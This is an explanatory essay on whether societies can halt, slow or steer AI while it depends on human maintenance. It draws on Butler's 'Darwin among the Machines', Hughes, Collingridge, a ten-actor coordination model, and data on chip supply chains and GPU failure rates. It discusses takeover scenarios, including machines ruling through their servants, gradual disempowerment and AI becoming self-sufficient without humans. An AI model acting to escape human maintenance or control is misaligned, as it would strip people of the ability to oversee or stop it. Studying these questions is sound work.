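# Whether societies keep control over the development of machine intelligence while it depends on human maintenance

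## What it means to control a technology that people maintain

Today's large artificial intelligence (AI) models run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that people maintain. Technicians replace failed chips, electricians look after the transformers and backup power, and other crews service the pumps and fans that carry away heat. If all of them stopped working, the computers would eventually stop too. These workers, or the societies they belong to, therefore seem able to halt machine intelligence (any computing system that does work which otherwise needs human thought) whenever they want. The English writer Samuel Butler doubted this as early as 1863, when he argued that machines would come to rule through the people who serve them.

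Like other complex technologies, computers need people to maintain them. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner observed that natural structures maintain themselves, whereas people can almost never build a complex artificial system and then leave it alone. It needs attention, rebuilding and repair for as long as it runs. Maintenance includes operating the equipment, supplying parts and power, replacing what wears out, and teaching newcomers how to do all this. It is less clear whether this work gives the people who do it a means of control or is a chore they cannot stop doing.

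### Three senses of control

The most basic kind of control is the physical ability to switch a system off. People have this control over a single data centre, since the operator can open the breakers and the grid company can cut the supply. But a model is also a file, and a second data centre may hold a copy, so stopping the technology can take much more than switching off one building.

The ability to decide to switch a technology off is separate from the physical ability to do it, and it is collective. The technician who could cut the power works for an employer, who loses revenue with every hour of downtime and could lose customers to a competitor. Each of them may prefer that everybody stop but have no reason to stop alone. Werner Heisenberg made a similar argument to his fellow German physicists in 1945, when they were prisoners and had just learned of the atomic bomb. In the recollection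 that Winner cites, he told them that the individual scientist is replaceable, and that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have found it a few years later. This is hard to fault as a claim about individuals, but it doesn't show what all the physicists could have done by agreement.

A decision to stop development also has to last. A government may be able to shut down every machine in its territory and have a majority for doing so, then lose the next election or see a neighbouring country continue. Some stops are temporary by design, such as a moratorium, which is agreed or ordered for a limited time or until stated conditions are met. Whether any stop lasts depends partly on factors that played no part in the decision, such as how easily outsiders can detect cheating and how many newcomers gain the means to develop the technology.

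A society can use its control to halt a technology, slow it, or redirect it. Halting ends its development or use, slowing makes it arrive later, and redirecting changes the form it takes. In practice these overlap. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2025), an interview with the historian Thomas Hughes, describes how wary small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for many years. This halted the technology in those towns but only delayed it for the country as a whole.

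From 1882, Parliament's regulations kept London's electricity supply within the boundaries of the old local authorities, which could not supervise or acquire a network that spread beyond them. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, counted 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies in greater London early in the twentieth century, when Chicago ran a single system from several large stations. This arrangement suited local government, but Londoners paid a good deal for electricity and used little of it compared with people in American and German cities.

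### Dependence in both directions

That a machine needs people settles very little about who is in charge, because people may also need the machine. A data centre depends on its technicians, but they depend on their wages, and a hospital or a bank may by now depend on the data centre. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel found a similar reversal in slavery, where the master seems independent but depends on the slave. Winner applies this idea to technology, arguing that people who rely for their existence on artificial systems that they neither understand nor control "are not at liberty to change those systems".

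One can judge how much leverage someone has by comparing what the other side would lose if that person withheld their contribution with what the person would lose by withholding it. Winner uses the relation between a household and its electricity company to separate dependence from mutual dependence. If the household cancels its contract, the company loses one bill among many thousands and would scarcely notice. If the company disconnects the household, the household loses its lights, its refrigerator and perhaps its heating. The company therefore has nearly all the leverage. This would shift if every household in the city withheld payment in the same month, because the company would then face ruin and could hardly disconnect everybody.

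One technician who walks out of a data centre is in the same position as the household, but if only a few people can repair a rare machine, they may be in the same position as the company.

The harm a stoppage does to a company and to everyone else can change over time. Large companies tend to buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions to protect themselves against interruption, according to *Momentum*, a short account of how technical systems expand. They can also stock spare parts and train replacements. Meanwhile, a stoppage does more harm to everyone else as more of daily life depends on the system. Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing their work and consent, so human labour would eventually lose its leverage.

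### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that earlier choices change the cost and likelihood of later ones. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, settled a dispute among railway companies over track width, and each mile of line they then laid to the standard made it more expensive to adopt a different width.

Lock-in is path dependence so strong that no single actor will bear the burden of leaving the chosen path. It often results less from technical merit than from sunk costs, routines, the need to coordinate and even small accidents, as Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity*. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how such accidents can determine the outcome.

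The need for maintenance can make a technology harder to give up. Winner describes a "technological imperative" by which anyone who chooses a technology must also supply everything it needs to work. A car is useless without factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. A society that runs its daily life on electricity has to build and maintain power stations, and its members come to regard any proposal to do otherwise as stupidity or malice. Maintaining a data centre may give people a way to control it, but it also obliges those who rely on it to keep it running. The more they rely on it, the less willing they will be to find out what happens if they stop.

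### Whether societies steer technology

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave one of the bleakest answers. He wrote about *la technique*, meaning all rational and fully efficient methods in every field of human activity, from office procedures to engines. He wrote that technique "has become autonomous", and he saw no room for human autonomy beside it. He called its growth self-augmentation. Winner, who takes Ellul seriously, explains self-augmentation as the ongoing work of thousands of people in science and engineering, backed by some widely cherished beliefs. On that reading, a process can depend on people at every point and still move as though nobody were directing it.

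Winner sets out the two claims on which strong technological determinism rests. The first is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting every pattern of life in it, and the second is that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. Few thinkers have held this view without reservation, though the anthropologist Leslie White did. The usual objection is that nobody can isolate technology as the cause, since climate, religion, markets and politics all act at the same time and shape technology as well. Another objection is that people choose. Jedlička takes up the historian Alex Roland's image of a door that people choose to open when they invent something, after which they must also decide whether to walk through.

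Winner grants much of this but still thinks the determinists have a point. One of his examples comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi of Finland, reindeer herders who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. They knowingly chose the machines to make herding faster, but they did not choose the consequences. Herders no longer spent the winter close to their animals, the reindeer went back to the wild, and the herds shrank. Many families could not afford to buy and maintain a snowmobile, so they sold their stock and left herding. A highly egalitarian society became hierarchical very quickly. Winner calls this kind of change drift. He prefers the word "somnambulism" to "determinism" for the politics that goes with it, because new technical arrangements take hold with hardly any debate. This view leaves some room for control, although he thought the remedies proposed in the 1970s were feeble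 compared with the size of the problem.

Scholars of the social shaping of technology look for the groups whose interests gave a machine its form. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker did this for the late nineteenth-century bicycle. As Hughes retells their study, sports cyclists, tourists, elderly men and women riders each posed different problems, producers responded with different machines, and the relative power of the groups determined which design survived. There was no single best bicycle for engineers to find. Cases like this and London's patchwork of frequencies are good evidence against the idea that technology simply follows an inner logic. They are much weaker evidence that people can stop a technology, since riders' influence on the bicycle's design does not show that anyone could have prevented the bicycle.

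Hughes tried to do justice to both sides by arguing that the balance of influence changes over time. People can deliberately control a technical system while it is young, but as it grows it acquires what he called momentum, and then shapes society more than society shapes it. Much of this momentum comes from people and their organizations. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes a passage in which Hughes describes how businesses, government agencies, professional societies and schools form around the technical core and add to its force. Hughes had seen this effect in the papers of the American inventor Elmer Sperry, who seldom found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital.

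Momentum need not last. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, add later phases to Hughes's scheme, in which people rebuild a mature system, fight over it or let it decline. Hughes's position is probably the easiest of all these to test, because it predicts that the same lever (anything an actor can withhold, forbid, fund or require) will change a young technology more than an old one.

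### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge explained the problem with acting early, which is the obvious advice if Hughes is right, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow, and the technology is part of "the whole economics and social fabric" (quoted in *The pacing problem the Collingridge dilemma technological determinism*, 2018).

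Collingridge called this a dilemma but never set it out as one. Croy (1996) did so in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*. A technology is hard to control early in its development because nobody knows what changes to make, and hard to control later because changes are costly and slow. This is partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that, by the late stage, groups with an interest in the technology's continuance have grown up around it and obstruct control.

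Neither half of the dilemma always holds. Some effects that people call unforeseeable could have been foreseen. Winner mentions the rising noise of cities, which planners could have anticipated and limited before it endangered health. Maintenance may be an exception to the other half. A mature technology still wears out, so the people who repair and supply it might keep some control over it long after the ordinary chances for control have gone.

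The following sections examine the evidence, starting with how much human work AI still needs and how hard that work would be to replace. China's chip factories, which have relied on foreign firms for parts and servicing, offer the most direct test of the leverage rule, because they show whether governments can slow a rival by withholding repairs and what this costs their own companies. The history of workers who resisted machines bears on whether labour has leverage when employers can hire other workers. Reactor designs and AI hardware help show how early a design choice becomes hard to change and whether anyone can reverse it later. Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes test whether a state can give up a technology within its reach, and whether the loss of skills helps make that decision last. The replacement of the refrigerants that destroyed ozone tests whether a treaty can redirect a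 technology. The pause that biologists placed on their own research tests whether a profession can bind itself, and the attempts to slow AI in 2026 raise the same question for competing companies and governments.

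## Samuel Butler's argument that machines would rule through those who serve them

Samuel Butler first made his argument in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter that *The Press* of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. He was then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand and had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving there in 1859, as Taylor and Dorin (2018) recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines. Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as rulers of the earth, and answered that people were making their own successors. He contrasted the rapid advance of machines, from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, with the slow development of animals and plants.

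Butler expanded the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator finds a country whose people destroyed most of their machines centuries earlier. Three chapters present "The Book of the Machines", the treatise by a learned professor that persuaded them to do it.

### The argument in steps

Butler never set out his argument as a list, but the letter and the novel together support this reconstruction:

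1. Machines vary in design, and some designs spread while others disappear.
2. People choose which designs spread, and people make the copies.
3. Anyone who neglects or destroys machines loses ground to rivals who look after theirs.
4. The continued advance of machines costs people as a whole more than it gives them.
5. So people go on serving machines although they could stop, and although all of them would be better off if everybody did.

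Butler illustrated the first premise with the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. For the second, he wrote that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. The professor in the novel argues that machines can have a reproductive system even if they cannot breed by themselves. Red clover cannot breed without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system, and people could be part of the machines' system in the same way. He also argues that a steam engine need not build another steam engine, because it is more like a city than a single creature, and separate specialised machines produce each of its parts.

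The argument depends mostly on its third premise, competition. The professor argues that machines cannot struggle against each other, so people do it for them, and that a person who fails to encourage good machines and scrap bad ones falls behind "in the race of competition" and may even die. Taylor and Dorin describe this as co-evolution driven by market economics. In co-evolution, two populations change together, each shaping what survives and spreads in the other.

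The professor's best example of people who could stop but don't is an engine driver. He can physically halt the train at any time, but because his employers provide his food and warmth, he will only want to halt it where they have decided or when something blocks the line. A technician in a data centre is in the same position. The professor then asks whether the people who direct the driver are any freer than he is. This question matters most for collective control, but Butler's narrator skips the answer because he finds the passage too obscure.

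Butler wrote that machines "serve that they may rule", but his argument doesn't require them to have a plan. People's separate choices need only add up to a result that favours machines and that few of those people would have chosen. The argument would be just as strong without the professor's many pages on whether a steam engine or a potato might be conscious.

### Ten actors who would all prefer to stop

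To see how the last three steps fit together, suppose that ten actors, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to maintain machines. An actor that maintains them gains 3 but makes each of the ten, including itself, lose 1.

If all ten actors maintain their machines, each gains 3 and loses 10, ending at −7. An actor that stops alone gains nothing and still loses 9 because of the other nine, so it ends at −9. If all ten stop, each ends at 0.

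| How many of the other nine maintain machines | Result for an actor that maintains | Result for an actor that stops |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −7 | −9 |
| 5 | −3 | −5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

Maintaining machines leaves an actor better off by 2 in every row, because the actor keeps the whole gain of 3 and bears only a tenth of the resulting harm. All ten actors can end up at −7 even if none of them is greedy, mistaken or fond of machines.

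A binding agreement lets the ten choose together between −7 and 0 instead of each deciding alone. It has to bind because an actor that cheats while the other nine comply gets 2 and leaves each of them at −1. A penalty of more than 2 would remove the temptation, provided that the others can detect cheating. The ten could also agree that the deal lapses for everyone as soon as anyone breaks it. A cheat caught at once would then end at −7 instead of 2. The threat is credible because each actor would want to resume once the agreement had ended.

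Smaller agreements help less. If four actors stop together, they improve slightly, from −7 to −6, while the six outsiders improve to −3 without giving anything up. If only three stop together, they stay at −7.

All of this depends on how much harm each actor does to everyone. If that harm were only 0.2, ten maintainers would each end at 1, better than the 0 they would get by stopping. The fourth premise would then fail, because people would still serve machines but would have no reason to regret it. With these numbers, the trap exists only when the harm is between 0.3 and 3. Below that range everyone gains from carrying on, and above it each actor would stop without any agreement.

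The professor hardly defends this premise. He admits that many of his compatriots would accept life as the machines' domestic animals because it promises better food and clothing at a lower price. His only answer is that the thought of anything surpassing his race horrifies him as much as the thought that his remote ancestors were not human. Butler admired Darwin and presumably believed that his own remote ancestors were not human, so he can hardly have expected this answer to convince anyone. The professor fears that humans will lose their rank, which people who care more about comfort may not consider a loss.

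### Kind treatment and the proof of servitude

In the letter, Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. If humanity died out, Butler wrote, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if they lost all their animals and all foreign trade.

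In Butler's argument, machines would look after people because they need them, but this would not give people any authority. A farmer likewise feeds his cattle because he depends on them, but they have no say in how he runs the farm. Butler also joked that eating meat has made animals happier, which suggests he thought people should take little comfort from the comparison.

The comparison overlooks that people, unlike cattle, can agree among themselves to withhold what they provide, by forming unions, passing laws and signing treaties. Machines' dependence on people could therefore give people real power over them, but only if people solve the problem that the ten actors face.

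The machines' kindness might also be temporary. Butler first wrote that helping machines reproduce would always be left to people, but conceded a few lines later that machines might develop reproductive organs of their own, because people want them to. In the novel, those who welcome domestication expect people to be happy as long as they remain useful to the machines, but do not discuss what happens afterwards.

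The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, Butler replies, the objection proves that servitude has already begun. But people cannot give up farming either, and it would be odd to conclude that wheat has enslaved them. Being unable to abolish all machines at once shows only that people depend on them.

A narrower, more useful test is whether a society can refuse a particular machine or the next improvement after deciding it is harmful. If it cannot, it has lost something it would normally call control.

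### How the Erewhonians stopped their machines

The Erewhonians did refuse, so by Butler's test they were not yet slaves. The professor feared how fast machines were changing and thought the existing ones harmless in themselves. He nevertheless wanted his country to destroy the more advanced of them while it still could. He proposed to undo every improvement of the previous three hundred years and would have preferred to go back five hundred.

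The country settled on 271 years. In *The Machines*, the last of the three chapters, Butler explains that this figure came from years of wrangling over a type of mangle, a laundry press popular with washerwomen. The Erewhonians eventually ruled the mangle dangerous and chose a limit just long enough to exclude it. They also banned all further invention. The law treated anyone who broke the ban as having typhus, which was one of the worst crimes because the country punished illness.

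The professor had warned that people had multiplied in reliance on steam, and that withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the population without any more food. In *Erewhon*, giving up machines brings deep misery, a reaction nearly restores them, and the civil war reportedly kills half the population. During the war the anti-machinists use every military improvement they know of and invent several new weapons. The third premise holds even for them, because they would probably lose if they gave up machines while their enemies kept them.

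After their victory, the anti-machinists stamped out all opposition, wrecked the more complicated machines, and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. About two hundred years before the narrator's visit, antiquarians began collecting the surviving fragments and worked out what each machine had done, but by then nobody wanted to use the machines. When the narrator arrives with a watch, the authorities put it in a museum and excuse him, since nobody has broken the law against machines for so long.

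Custom therefore kept the ban in place once ignorance no longer did. Geography must have helped too. Mountains cut Erewhon off, and it has no neighbour whose machines could threaten it, so the race of competition ended with the civil war. Because this is fiction, it cannot show that such a ban would work, but it does show that Butler thought one would require a single authority, an enormous loss of life and no foreign rivals.

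### Machines as human limbs

Only one Erewhonian seriously tried to answer the professor. He argued that a machine is a limb kept outside the body. In his view, someone digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own together. He called man a "machinate mammal" and held that civilisation and machinery had developed each other.

Taylor and Dorin describe a second letter to *The Press*, *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), in which Butler presented machines as extensions of the body that improve people's abilities and change the environment in which they evolve.

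If machines are limbs, it makes little sense to ask whether they rule us, because a limb is part of the person who uses it. The question is then how power is divided among people. The second author observes that a rich man who can hire a special train has more limbs than a poor man who must walk, and he proposes to classify people by their horsepower. His one worry is that machines will make people's powers so equal that competition weakens and the human body degenerates.

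This reply does away with the language of masters and servants, but the ten actors are still in the same position. A country that grows an extra limb still gains an advantage over one that doesn't, and it can still harm everybody by doing so. Armaments are limbs in this sense, and nations have been unable to stop building them. The second author needs to deny the fourth premise, and he comes close when he credits machinery with most of what raises people above other animals.

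### How seriously Butler meant it

In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter sent soon after the novel appeared, Butler told Darwin that he had not seriously meant the theory that machines would supplant humanity, and called it "obviously absurd". He had first developed it for fun and then used it to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler argued from the order of nature to divine government. In the preface to the novel's second edition, Samuel Butler denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and accused a book he did not name of the "specious misuse of analogy".

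This letter may understate how seriously Butler took the idea. He was writing to a man he revered, after reviewers had accused him of mocking that man's theory, so he had a strong motive to play the idea down. He had also kept returning to it, in two newspaper letters, an 1865 article for a London paper and finally the novel. In his 1901 preface he wrote that the second newspaper letter had led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit*, which he thought quite sound. According to the web commentary *darwin among the machines*, the critic Lewis Mumford took the whole 1863 letter seriously except for its call to destroy every machine.

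Butler's confession that he was satirising argument by analogy is most useful for showing which of his claims deserve suspicion. Analogy is the basis for his claims that an engine eats, that it has a pulse and that its makers resemble bees. But his claim that people who abandon useful machines lose to people who keep them doesn't depend on any likeness between machines and animals. It can be checked against cases, and its truth doesn't depend on whether Butler was joking.

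### From Butler to evolutionary biology

Later writers often took up Butler's theme of dependence. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), as Taylor and Dorin summarise it, rebellious robots surround the factory that makes them. The people inside can bargain only with the secret formula, without which the robots will die out. They control the robots' reproduction, the service that Butler had once expected to remain under human control.

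The British mathematician Alan Turing mentioned Butler by name in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, so people should expect them to take control eventually, in the way *Erewhon* describes. His mechanism differs somewhat from Butler's, because Turing's machines take control by being more intelligent, whereas Butler's engine driver is already unfree beside a machine with no intelligence. In another broadcast that year, Turing allowed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he did not consider whether the people able to turn it off would be willing to do so.

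The historian George Dyson borrowed the title of Butler's letter for his 1997 book *Darwin among the Machines*. The book helped keep the letter in circulation, and Nicholas Carr wrote on his blog, Rough Type, that he had known the letter mainly through Dyson's quotations.

The biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask a more exact version of Butler's question in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* They consider whether growing dependence between people and AI could join them into a single unit on which natural selection acts. An earlier merger of this kind, between two microbes, produced the complex cells of animals and plants. One microbe gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy.

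Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that a merger would require combinations of people and AI to vary, reproduce as combinations and pass on their characteristics, so that selection could favour some combinations over others. Present language models do not meet these conditions, because developers retrain and update them and the human–AI pair does not reproduce as a unit. They could come closer if, for example, each child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents had used.

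His business example is closer to Butler's argument. Companies compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and decision procedures in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff around it. Competition would then favour the combinations of system and staff that copied themselves most reliably. Companies would probably hire, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the system, which would put staff in a position similar to that of Butler's engine driver.

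The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where Rainey works, calls this idea speculative in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, its account of the 2025 paper. According to a press release on idw, a German science news service, the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. If that is right, the biology doesn't make a merger inevitable, and the collective choice in the ten-actor example remains open.

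### Whether machines are more like livestock than rivals

The strongest reason to doubt Butler may be that people do the selecting. Breeders choose cows for their milk, and nobody expects dairy cattle to gain power over people. An opponent in *Erewhon* says much the same about the steam engine, which he calls just "a more economical kind of horse". Machines exist because they are useful, and any that stop being useful will die out, so selection ought to keep them obedient.

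The professor replies that the servant becomes the master by imperceptible steps, and that people would already suffer terribly if they gave up machines. This shows that people depend on machines but not much more, since they also depend on livestock. The ten-actor example is a better answer, because each owner selects machines that are useful to him, and a machine can be useful to every owner and still harm the owners as a group. Selecting machines this way guarantees that they obey particular people, but the result may still be one that none of those people wants.

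Rainey replies instead that having created AI "would confer no protection". Once selection acts on the combination of people and AI, it does not matter which partner produced the other, and the human partner could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate. This answer is more radical but less secure, because it applies only if such combinations begin to reproduce.

Until then, the livestock comparison partly holds. A breeder who dislikes how a herd is developing can choose different parents for the next generation without slaughtering the herd. People who still design, build and repair their machines have a similar opportunity to change how the machines develop, though anyone who does so alone may lose out to competitors.

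## The human work that keeps artificial intelligence running

People still make, power and repair the hardware of artificial intelligence at every stage, from mining to power generation, which gives them some control over how AI develops. But these workers differ greatly in how easily an employer could replace them and in how soon AI would stop without them.

### From quartz to a finished chip

The supply chain for an AI chip begins with very pure quartz. Two companies produced it in the United States in 2025, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, according to Goodin's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026). Workers mine the rock, then crush, wash and sort it and treat it with chemicals and heat. Manufacturers make the quartz into crucibles, the vessels in which they melt silicon for chips. ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene*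 gives an estimate that 70% to 90% of the world's crucibles for chip silicon are made from Spruce Pine quartz.

Both companies closed on 26 September 2024 ahead of Hurricane Helene, which damaged roads, railways and the phone network. One of them, Sibelco, resumed production on 10 October, according to the minerals consultancy Project Blue. Sibelco said output would return to full capacity gradually. A longer stoppage would first have affected the companies that grow silicon crystals, once they had used up their crucibles, and data centres much later.

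Goodin reports that most uses of this quartz have no economic substitute. This is partly because synthetic quartz, which can replace it, costs far more. In April 2025 China announced a deposit of over 35 million tons that tested at 99.995% to 99.998% purity, slightly below the 99.999% from Spruce Pine. The two companies at Spruce Pine could probably delay chipmakers and greatly raise their costs, but not stop them permanently.

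Crystal growers melt polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon, in crucibles and pull it into cylinders, which they slice into wafers. Schnebele (2026), in *Silicon*, counts three polysilicon producers in the United States. Five companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea make most of the world's wafers. If all five stopped, chip factories would have wafers only until their stocks ran out.

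The factories, known as fabs, print circuits onto the wafer layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light, and according to Tom's Hardware, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that use it. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and sales of 535 machines of all kinds. ASML says its engineers maintain machines at customers' fabs, where they now use AI to diagnose faults and plan preventive maintenance. A fab that lost these engineers would keep running for a while, but worn parts would spoil more and more of its chips. Some governments have tried to exploit this dependence by restricting the servicing of chip tools.

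Much of what engineers in chip factories know is tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice because documents don't fully capture it. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that these engineers learn through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organisations have found their expertise hard to copy.

The last manufacturing step, packaging, joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does much of the packaging. If the memory makers stopped production, finished processors would pile up with no memory to attach to them.

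Far more sites can house and power the chips. There are thousands of data centres, and many power stations could supply them, though each data centre usually relies on one local grid. AI Impacts notes that people run the power plants and also make and install the grid's countless parts, any of which can break. If grid workers stopped working, data centres would soon be running on backup generators, which typically have enough fuel for a few days at most.

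### How often the hardware fails

Companies train large AI models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) that work in step on one calculation, so a single fault can stop them all. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults.

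In a later Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The rate for the smaller Llama 3 run, with eight GPUs to a server, was about 3.8, so reliability had improved.

At 100,000 GPUs, however, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, or 6.4 a day per 1,000 servers. Either very large clusters fail more often per server, or the two figures cover different events. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of operations on 504 GPUs, cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000. Network links alone could account for that many. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites a calculation in which each link lasts five years on average. At that rate, 100,000 links would produce a failure about every 26 minutes.

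Software handles most of these failures by detecting the fault, removing the server and restarting the job, so Meta's 32,000 GPUs still spent 95% to 97% of their time on useful training. Some faults clear after a reboot. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which covers two and a half years of errors on 1,168 GPUs, describes one kind that requires the operator to clear all work from the server and restart it.

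People have to repair whatever a restart can't fix, and they look for faults that software can't locate. At Meta, 37 of the 678 recorded interruptions involved corrupted numbers. Engineers traced them to seven servers in investigations that took several hours to several days.

It is harder to say how much hardware fails permanently. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two very different results. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, but a study of 256 GPUs found that restarts could resolve 73%. A count of removed servers would overstate the number that are broken, because operators also remove servers that only look unreliable.

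Reported failure rates also vary. *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes the data scientist David Bader, who says that about 9% of GPUs fail each year, compared with roughly 5% of ordinary processors. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with the vendor having to make many of the repairs.

The popular claim that AI chips last three years at most has weak support. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces it to an anonymous Google employee whom an anonymous investor quoted on social media. He prefers data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its coolest cages, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from just over 60% to over 90%, depending on how close the GPU sat to the cold air. Newer chips draw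 more power, so they may not last as long.

### How long a cluster would run without maintenance

These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if the staff abandoned a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers while the grid and the cooling kept working. Software would still restart jobs and isolate faulty servers, but nobody would repair anything.

If a constant fraction *r* of the working servers drops out each day, the share still working after *t* days is e^(−*rt*), and half are gone after about 0.69/*r* days. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 failures a day per 1,000 servers. If restarts fix 23% of them, as at ByteDance, the cluster loses up to 1.8 servers per 1,000 each day. At that rate, half are gone after about 390 days. The table repeats this calculation for the other rates and, for GPU failures, is based on the assumption that one dead GPU takes its whole server out of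 use.

| Basis for the estimate | Servers lost per day, per 1,000 working | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Meta at 100,000 GPUs, restarts fix 23% | 4.9 | 5 months |
| Bader, 9% of GPUs fail each year | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Meta at 32,000 GPUs, restarts fix 23% | 1.8 | 13 months |
| IBM, 5% a month | 1.7 | 14 months |
| IBM, 2% a month | 0.7 | 34 months |
| Meta at 32,000 GPUs, restarts fix 73% | 0.6 | 37 months |
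| Titan's coolest cages, 5% of GPUs in three years | 0.4 | 5 years |

The estimates run from five months to five years, and most lie between one and three years. Several of the failure rates are probably too high, because some failures that persist after a restart are software bugs, and because when one GPU fails, software can sometimes keep using the server's other seven. The Titan figure is too low because it counts only GPU failures.

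The assumption about cooling matters more than any of this. Only two of Meta's 678 interruptions came from the cooling system, but Meta's technicians were maintaining it. Without them, one failed pump could shut down a whole data hall long before its chips wore out.

Losing servers would disrupt the running of a finished model least. A company can run many copies of a model, each on a small group of servers, so the service would shrink gradually.

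Training a new model would stop much sooner. At one failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would permanently lose between 22 and 62 servers a day, depending on how many failures a restart can fix. A reserve of 250 spare servers would last between four and twelve days. After that, the method that Salpekar and colleagues describe would let training continue on fewer groups of GPUs. But at the rate Meta found on its smaller cluster, another server would start silently corrupting calculations every three or four days, with no engineer to trace the fault. A large training run would probably fail or go wrong within weeks. AI models may well learn to trace these faults themselves, since the work is mostly done in software, but somebody would still have to replace the servers.

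If everyone stopped working, not only the data-centre staff, the power grid would probably fail within days or weeks, and the cluster would then shut down whatever the condition of its chips.

### What a shortage of new chips would do

If the supply of new chips were cut, existing chips would keep running for years. Companies replace chips mainly because better ones become available. Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which reportedly uses twice the power of the older A100 but does five times the work. An operator short of electricity therefore has good reason to replace chips that still function.

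How long AI chips stay useful is disputed, partly because the answer affects company profits. In Fortune (2026), an investment analyst likens buying GPUs to restocking a supermarket, whereas Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says the company's chips and servers have a useful life of five to six years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* questions such figures, arguing that there are too few buyers for old chips and noting that the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 chip fell from over $8 to around $2.50. Bader estimates that a chip is useful for training for 18 to 24 months, then for running finished models for about five years.

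A company that lost access to new chips could serve its existing customers for years, but within about two years it would be training on hardware that its competitors had abandoned. Withholding chips is therefore much more effective at slowing the development of AI than at shutting down existing AI. A grid operator, by contrast, can stop a data centre almost immediately but cannot prevent a rival from building another one elsewhere.

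### When AI might no longer need people

All of this leverage would disappear if AI could maintain itself. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a test for this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it has enough chips, factories, power plants and robots to keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

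Cotra's test concerns what companies have built as well as what AI could do in principle. An AI able to run a power station would still fail the test if people had kept that job for themselves and given the AI no robots. She does not expect this gap to last. She thinks AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers will race to automate their own work, so regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay widespread use by no more than a couple of years.

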